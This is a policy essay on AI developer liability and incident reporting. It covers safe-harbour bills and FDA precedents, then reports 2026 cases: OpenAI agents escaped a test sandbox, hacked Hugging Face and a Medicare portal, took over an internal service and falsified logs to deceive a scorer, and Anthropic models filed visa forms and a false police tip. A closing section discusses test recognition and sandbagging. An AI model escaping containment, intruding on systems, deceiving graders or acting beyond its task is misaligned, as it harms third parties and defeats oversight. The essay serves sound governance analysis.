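To qualify for immunity, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so carelessness alone would not disqualify a developer. A developer might be reckless if its staff read an alert that a customer was planning an attack and did nothing, but it would probably be only negligent if nobody noticed that the alert system was badly designed. Immunity would save a careful developer legal costs and the risk that a jury wrongly finds it liable. A careless developer would benefit more, because it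 would avoid paying all the damages it would otherwise owe.

The developer must also have published a "safety and security protocol" and followed it before release. The protocol has to summarise seven things:

1. How the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms.
2. What results would count as a critical risk, and what it might do then.
3. Its safeguards, and how it judges whether they work.
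4. "Whether and how" it will use outside assessors.
5. How it protects its models, including unreleased weights, from theft and tampering.
6. How it will monitor models that it deploys itself, and respond to harm.
7. How it decides that a model needs further assessment.

The bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could satisfy the fourth by writing that it will use no outside assessors. It could also redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. The bill requires the developer to have followed the protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so a company could publish an excellent monitoring plan, abandon it a week after release, and still meet this condition.

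The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, summarising the test results and the steps it took to deal with any risks. It can qualify for immunity even if the results are bad. For example, a developer could report that its model gave useful advice on making a weapon, describe a weak fix, and still qualify unless a court found the release reckless.

A developer needs neither document if it does not reasonably foresee a "material difference" in abilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. This exception is sensible for a minor update, but the developer makes the comparison itself.

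A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's Code of Practice, or by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. These routes bring in outsiders and are much better than the main one. But the agency would not have to finish its tests before release, let alone conclude that the model was safe.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer, from the company's global affairs team, testified in favour and warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". A spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

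Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic preferred SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and report catastrophic risks. As it then stood, SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

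Legal scholars sharply criticized SB 3444. Weil told Munis that it offered "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement. Lior said it set the bar very low and that intent would be very hard to prove. Cunningham himself soon thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping relief from liability.

The Secure AI Project, a group that campaigns for stronger AI laws, said 90 per cent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as the group described it, mentioned no conditions, so the poll is weak evidence about whether people would oppose protecting only companies that publish their safety tests.

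Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony from May in which Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, on OpenAI's behalf, that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had said nothing about this shield. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which makes publishing a protocol and a report only a condition of the immunity. Without the shield, there would be almost nothing left to support. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

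By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, originally SB 3261. The Illinois House passed it unanimously that month, and it became the state's frontier AI law in July. It requires yearly outside audits and gives developers no immunity.

### Immunity for documentation, or for a certificate

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), introduced in June 2025, would protect developers in a narrower setting. A developer would be immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. Her office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly.

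Before deployment, the developer would have to publish two documents and keep them up to date. The first is a model card covering the training data, test methods, performance, limitations and safeguards. The second is the "model specification", the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including the system prompt and the guidance given to human raters. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to explain each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals plainly about known ways the product fails.

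In the hospital example, the dead patient's family could not sue a developer that met these conditions, though they could still sue the doctor. The argument is that a doctor who knows a tool sometimes omits allergies can check the patient's record. In the pharmacy example, the developer would have no immunity, because the mother used the chat service herself.

The RISE Act also covers what happens after release, which SB 3444 mostly does not cover. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that its model drops allergies from summaries. It has until 31 March to update its documents. If it still has not done so by 10 April, and a patient dies that day because the doctor had no warning, the immunity does not apply. If the patient had died on 20 March, before the deadline, the family would have to show that the developer had been reckless or had committed wilful misconduct or fraud.

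The RISE Act does not set a standard for the tests themselves. A model card need only be as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so if every developer tested badly, an honest description of a bad test would be enough. Judge Hand refused to accept other owners' practice as a defence for the tug owner, and the act would partly restore that defence. The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*.

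California's SB 813 was meant to solve this problem by having outsiders check the model. In the version state Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed in 2025, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury would be a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Supporters, including a group of academics, thought independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency could. Unlike immunity under SB 3444, a certificate could be withdrawn after release.

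The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out the objections to the bill. Certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. They would audit their own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could not change their plans. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier. The liability defence also covered deployers, so a company that noticed serious faults in its certified self-driving cars could keep them on the road and, if one killed a pedestrian, owe the family nothing.

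McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. That would have changed little in a negligence case, where the victim has to prove carelessness anyway. The bill no longer contained even the presumption when Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for approving auditors by 2028 but does not require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

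The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, had asked for something close to this. It argued that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care, and should be free to reject a bad one. Under that rule, testing well still helps a developer in court, but does not give it the certainty that a safe harbour is meant to provide.

### What approval is worth in older law

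Makers of medical products have long argued that government approval should protect them from lawsuits. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the argument for some medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before sale. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held that negligence and strict liability claims impose such requirements, so Riegel could not sue over the approved design or label.

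Justice Antonin Scalia explained that a legislature might want this result because a jury sees the patient whom a device injured, but the patients it helped "are not represented in court". Regulators can consider both groups. The same argument could apply to a general-purpose model with millions of satisfied users.

But makers got this protection only after a demanding review. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application, could ask for more data, and approved a device only if it found reasonable assurance that the device was safe and effective. After approval, the maker needed permission for any change affecting safety and had to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Victims could still sue if the maker broke the federal rules.

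Few devices went through that process. In 2005 the FDA approved 32 through it and let 3,148 onto the market by a quicker route, mostly because they were "substantially equivalent" to older ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had held that clearance by the quicker route did not block negligence and strict liability claims, because the FDA reviewed those devices for equivalence rather than safety. SB 3444's exemption for models with no "material difference" from earlier ones resembles that route, except that the developer, not a regulator, would decide what was equivalent.

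Even full approval does not protect the makers of brand-name drugs in the same way. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but in *Wyeth v Levine* (2009) the Court let her keep a jury award of $6.7 million for inadequate warnings. Congress had never barred such claims for drugs as it had for devices, and the manufacturer remained responsible for its label "at all times". The manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA, and at least 20 similar amputations had been reported since the 1960s.

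The two rulings differ mainly because of what Congress wrote, not because of how carefully the FDA reviewed each product. Both concern federal law overriding state law, so they would not stop Illinois from changing its own liability rules. But they help show what the public received in exchange for protection.

| Source of protection | Who sets the safety standard? | Who must check the evidence before release? | What can victims still sue over? |
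|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444, main route | The developer | The developer | Intentional or reckless conduct, and smaller harms |
| RISE Act | The developer, with documentation as rigorous as its peers' | The developer | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, late updates that cause harm, and use outside professional services |
| SB 813 as introduced | A private certifier | The certifier | Intentional misconduct |
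| Full FDA approval of a device | The FDA | The FDA | Breaches of federal requirements |

In her dissent in *Riegel*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that even the FDA's review could miss dangers, leaving people hurt by an approved device without compensation. That objection is much stronger when the company has reviewed its own model. Even good tests call for caution, because evidence of harm can arrive after release. In *Wyeth*, reports of amputations kept arriving after the FDA first approved Phenergan, and a developer likewise keeps learning about its model from logs and complaints.

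A safe harbour would therefore be easier to defend if it covered only the danger that an independent evaluator had tested for, and ended if the developer learned of new evidence and failed to act. Illinois's audits would not be enough to support such a safe harbour, because a developer with a weak framework can pass them.

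## Would the reporting rules have caught the incidents of 2026?

The duties to monitor, report and pay for harm all depend on someone discovering that a model has gone wrong. In 2026 AI agents entered several organisations' systems without permission. Enough is now public about these cases to check who discovered them, how long that took, and whether the law required a report.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

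In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was a research model the company never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Agents running on the two models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI later published.

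| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a hacking test, but they decide it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut the service down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
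| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to suspect its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had found the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites sources who told Reuters that OpenAI had no idea what had happened until after the attack was over. These accounts can both be true, because an internal alert did lead OpenAI to its agents, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attacker as an autonomous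 AI system, but the company did not yet know whose it was. By the time the two companies compared evidence, Hugging Face had come across the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have traced the attack even if OpenAI had said nothing.

The known damage was limited. The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

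### Incidents that took longer to surface

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems during tests. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a breakout within days of OpenAI's announcement.

The breach of a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI told the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, in an email to an address for security tips from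 the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he believed the agent had not accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

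*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and in early October told the police, who criticised the delay.

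Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins it disclosed earlier, and says their effects were minimal.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A warning would have been most useful in those months, before the attack on Hugging Face.

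### California's four categories

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's wording mostly explains their conclusion.

The categories for access to a model's weights and for loss of control both require a death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but nobody is known to have been hurt, so neither category applies.

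It is less clear whether the attack fits the category for harm from a catastrophic risk. The damage was far below $1 billion, so the category applies only on the wider reading, which counts harm the attack could foreseeably have caused. The statute lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as dangerous conduct. Many companies also build on models they download from Hugging Face, so an attacker who tampered with those models could do a great deal of harm. But these agents were looking for help with their test, and a developer could reasonably conclude that damage on that scale was unlikely.

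The deception category comes closest, because it requires no injury. METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents researched ways to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would read those records and fail them for cheating. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false entries, all small in scale.

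SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion probably doesn't apply, because the test measured hacking skill and its instructions limited agents to one specified weakness in the target. A developer might argue that the agents deceived a scorer rather than the company, but the scorer was one of the company's controls.

The harder condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's technical report has evidence on both sides. It describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, but it also reports that in later tests the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The officials' conclusion is defensible, but for this category it depends on a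 judgement about risk.

The timing makes that judgement harder. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. A company that classified the incident in July might not have known the facts that bring it closest to the threshold. SB 53 does not require an investigation, even though the findings of one can determine whether the incident must be reported.

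### The European definition

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the break-in. That does not prove the law required it to, because a cautious company may report an incident without conceding that it had to.

The AI Act's own definition fits the case poorly. Nobody died or suffered a known injury, and Hugging Face rebuilt the affected systems, so any disruption was reversible. "Serious harm to property" might include the cost of investigating and rebuilding, but the phrase is vague. If the agents reached personal data, the incident might also have breached obligations that protect fundamental rights. Hugging Face was still checking for effects on customers' data when it published its account.

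The answer is clearer under the EU's Code of Practice because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. The five-day reporting period would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, so a report would have been due by 25 July.

OpenAI could still argue that the Act's exemptions for research and testing covered the whole episode. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents involved used the research model and about 5 per cent used GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemptions are easier to claim for the research model, which was never released, than for Sol, which the company offers to the public.

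The table applies both sets of rules to each case. Most of the entries are judgements, since no court has interpreted either definition.

| Incident | How it came out | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under EU rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI its own role on 21 July | No, according to officials, though the deception category is arguable | Probably, under the Code, unless a research exemption applies |
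| Anthropic's models in three organisations' systems | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | Probably not, without injury or catastrophic risk | Possibly, as a serious security breach |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | OpenAI told the agency on 10 September | Probably not, for the same reason | Doubtful, because the harm was limited and outside the EU |
| Anthropic's visa applications | Anthropic told the government, and the public in October | No | Probably not |
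| Anthropic's false police tip | Anthropic told the police in early October | No | Probably not |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases | OpenAI had published them by mid-October | Only those that fit one of the four categories | Only those with a listed harm or a serious security breach |

Even a legally required report might not have reached the victim, because it would have gone to officials in California or Brussels. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, the report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia. But the Australian government would have had to rely on Californian officials to pass the report on. A separate duty to notify the affected organisation would be simpler and faster.

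### What the outside investigation added

OpenAI said in its July statement that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. This was the investigators' most useful finding, because hiding the answers better would not remove that motive.

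They also traced the trouble to the test. Its creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another while doing so. About 1,200 took part in the shared discussion, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Other developers could use this finding immediately by checking their own tests for impossible tasks.

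Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. OpenAI had planned on two, but it invited them back twice and gave them many more transcripts when they pointed out gaps. It did not pay them but supplied computing credits worth about $400,000. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was one of the models used in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The data was also missing a small part of the attacking agents' activity.

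OpenAI set the dates and questions the investigation covered. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, what it planned to fix, or the agents' later takeover of some of its own systems. Their report therefore cannot settle whether staff should have stopped the tests on 27 June or kept them off after 5 July, which is what a regulator would most want to know. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the arrangement. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

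The outside investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator whose access does not depend on the company's goodwill would have less reason to worry about this.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. GovAI would require independent investigations of serious cases.

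### Proposals to lower the threshold

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier bill, SB 1047, and sign a narrower law. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when, for example, a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York's original bill took a similar approach. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have disputed how much the break-in increased that risk, but it could not have argued that no report was required because nobody was injured.

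OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. The company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better throughout development. It would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

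That definition would cover the attacks on Hugging Face and Medicare, and probably Anthropic's break-ins. It would probably leave out the visa applications and the false police tip, which bypassed nobody's security. It might also leave out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service in early July, because the service didn't belong to a third party. The new definition matters more than the extension to training, since SB 53 already covers some internal use and the Hugging Face case fell outside that law mainly because it did too little harm.

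OpenAI may also gain from stricter rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an executive, Darren Kimura, who thinks rivals may be less able to absorb the cost. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's possible gain is a reason to examine who would have to comply, but it doesn't make the proposed definition worse at catching break-ins.

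In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order cannot change SB 53's definition of an incident, because that requires legislation.

The federal government took a more active stance in October, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links to Anthropic's disclosures about government systems. A White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, though Congress has passed no law requiring this. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on a "super intelligence control incident". The term covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls,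 even if no outsider is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like such an incident. The takeover of OpenAI's internal service does too. The agencies also included near misses in the guidance, and asked developers to preserve evidence and analyse root causes.

### Did voluntary disclosure work?

There is a good case for SB 53's narrow scope. OpenAI told the public about its role a day after finding that its agents were connected to the attack, whereas SB 53 would have given it 15 days to tell the state in confidence. It later published a long technical report, when the law would have required only a short statement. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications even though nobody had processed them. The law's narrow scope did not prevent these disclosures, and it spared California's small office from sorting through minor cases.

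But OpenAI disclosed the break-in five days after Hugging Face did, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Before OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so staying silent would have been risky. Fortune (2026) reported that even after the announcement, AI executives demanded more details, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions while the company investigated.

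The Medicare breach is a better test of voluntary disclosure, because the Australian government had not noticed it. OpenAI told the agency at least 29 days after recording the breach internally, and during that time it publicly asked California for stricter rules. The company was reviewing an enormous number of runs and may have needed time to confirm what it had found, but a 72-hour deadline would have required at least a preliminary warning. The known cases also do not show how often companies fail to disclose incidents. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms.

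The strongest evidence for a lower reporting threshold is OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal service. If the law had required developers to report any serious failure of their controls, New York's 72-hour deadline would have made the report due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

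Officials might not have understood the danger in three days. OpenAI's own incident leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another, although another team had seen some of them in May. But preparing a report might have led someone to connect the warnings from May, June and July before the tests resumed. OpenAI now accepts that some of these warnings could have prompted an earlier response.

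A lower threshold would help less with incidents that nobody has found yet. OpenAI emailed Australia 83 days after the Medicare breach, and up to 54 of those days passed before its security team recorded the breach. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip. Since no reporting deadline starts until the developer at least suspects an incident, a company that monitors its agents poorly can report late without breaking the law. The monitoring duty in OpenAI's proposal is therefore at least as important as its new definition, provided the law also sets a minimum standard for how closely developers must monitor their agents.

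## How much does testing before release show about safety afterwards?

A developer defending a model in court or to a regulator will usually cite its tests first. It may be able to show that it asked the model thousands of questions about medicines before release and found no errors. It could use that record to support two different claims, that it took reasonable care and that the model was safe.

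A developer may run every test that an expert would have recommended and still release a model with a fault that none of them could reveal, and a developer that skips the tests may happen to release a safe one. Test records can also count against a developer. If the tests revealed a dosage error and the company released the model anyway, the records prove that it knew of the danger.

In a negligence case, the court judges the developer's testing by what the developer could reasonably have known and done at the time. A regulator deciding whether a model may stay on the market needs to know how often it will fail in the future, and the developer's diligence is only indirect evidence of that.

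### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the developer in the pharmacy example asks its model 30,000 dosage questions and every answer is right. If the model fails each question independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* questions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *n* is 30,000, that chance is about 5 per cent. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. More generally, under what statisticians call the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure.

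Even a low rate can mean a great many failures in a popular model.

| Independent tests with no failures | Highest failure rate still allowed | Failures that rate would cause in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

These figures assume that the marker, which is often another AI model, catches every mistake. If it misses half of them, 30,000 tests with no recorded mistakes rule out only error rates above 1 in 5,000. The figures also assume that the questions are new to the model. A developer that finds 20 errors, trains the model until it gets those questions right, and then repeats the same test learns little about how the model answers other questions.

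Above all, the test questions have to resemble the ones people will ask. If all 30,000 gave the child's weight in kilograms, the clean result is no evidence about the answers given to parents who write in pounds. It is also poor evidence that the developer took care, because any developer with American customers could have foreseen that parents would use pounds.

### Models that recognise a test

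Tests can differ from real use in ways that the model itself can detect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use, using records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

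In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers found an even wider gap between their own tests and real use. They had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with only 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

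Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that strengthening or weakening the internal signals linked to test awareness in several open models significantly changed how safely the models behaved, though *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far a model's own values bias its answers, found that the bias fell sharply when a note in each prompt said that it was part of a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave when tempted. But in other experiments, on eight open-weight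 models, adding or removing remarks about being tested usually made little difference to the answers.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate its safety. Tests could also understate a model's safety. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has noticed that its actions have no consequences.

Developers can check for this problem, but not very reliably. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being tested during safety tests and during real use. The rates were similar except in one test, which involved attempts to get around the model's safeguards. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models and found internal signals that distinguished tests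 from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers did not hint at this distinction, and the internal signals barely predicted which ones did.

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would not have been reliable. The refusal was more informative than a result showing no problems would have been from the same tests.

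### Abilities that testers miss

Testers can miss a model's dangerous ability if their prompts don't bring it out. Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of prompts matters for one ability, recognizing tests. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them on every model. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model from a list of 20. The fixed set understated models' ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5.4 did about equally well either way, but nobody could have known in advance which models the fixed set would suit.

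A gap of 0.08 is modest, and recognizing tests is not the same as planning a cyberattack, so this result does not show that developers routinely miss dangerous abilities. But the results of a test for help with weapons also depend on the prompts. If the model gives no useful help, the developer knows only that these testers did not get any with these prompts and tools. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A court should therefore ask how hard the testers tried, including whether they had expert help and access to a version without the usual refusals.

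### New uses, tools and training

Developers can also fail to test for a problem because they do not expect it to matter. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in formal tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. In a negligence case over harm from the update, the testers' remarks might matter more than the tests the model had passed.

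The ways people use a model also change. Williams and colleagues took past conversations, had newer models write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to predict the rate after release. Their predictions were wrong by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in the older sample may also have differed from ChatGPT's later users, so the age of the conversations is probably not the only reason for the larger error.

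A deployer can then add tools that the developer never tested. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes an experiment that added the same supporting software to different models. One model's score on a measure of alignment rose to the maximum, while another's did not change. In the pharmacy example, two deployers might use the same model, but only one might add a calculator that removes the dosage error. A test of the model alone would then wrongly predict how one of the two products behaves.

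Extra training can change a model even more. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. A developer's tests of the original would provide almost no evidence of how a customised copy like that one behaves, so a developer that lets customers train copies needs some way to test or monitor them too.

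### When tests do predict behaviour

Tests have also led companies to change releases. After testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It therefore released the model in May 2025 with stricter filters on such requests and tighter security for the model's weights. The test results were good reason to take these precautions, although they did not prove that the model was dangerous.

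Evidence of this kind avoids much of the statistical problem, because a single clear demonstration can show that a failure is possible. To show that the failure is very rare, a developer would need millions of clean tests.

Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that a developer can also predict how often a model will misbehave. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions before looking at what the model had done after release.

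When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. For banned content, the only category in which they could compare the method with OpenAI's conventional tests, the method was right 92 per cent of the time and the conventional tests 54 per cent, little better than chance. The conventional tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Such tests are still useful for finding out how a model behaves under pressure, but a developer claims too much if it cites them as evidence of how often its model will fail.

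The new method also made large mistakes. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For GPT-5.4's misbehaviour as a whole, the method predicted no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, mainly because many rates had barely changed. It did better than that assumption on the rates that had changed, which matter most when a developer is deciding whether to release a new model.

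The sample left out business customers and anyone using the model through the API, so it would not have included the mother's conversation with the pharmacy's chat service. Williams and colleagues also did not expect to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in fewer than about 0.003 per cent of conversations, a rate that could still mean 30,000 cases in a billion conversations.

### What happened to approved drugs

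Medicine has a longer record of testing before sale, and that testing misses some safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, the FDA had acted on new safety problems with 32 per cent of them, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). It took 123 actions in all: 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. For half of the affected drugs, the first action came at least 4.2 years after approval.

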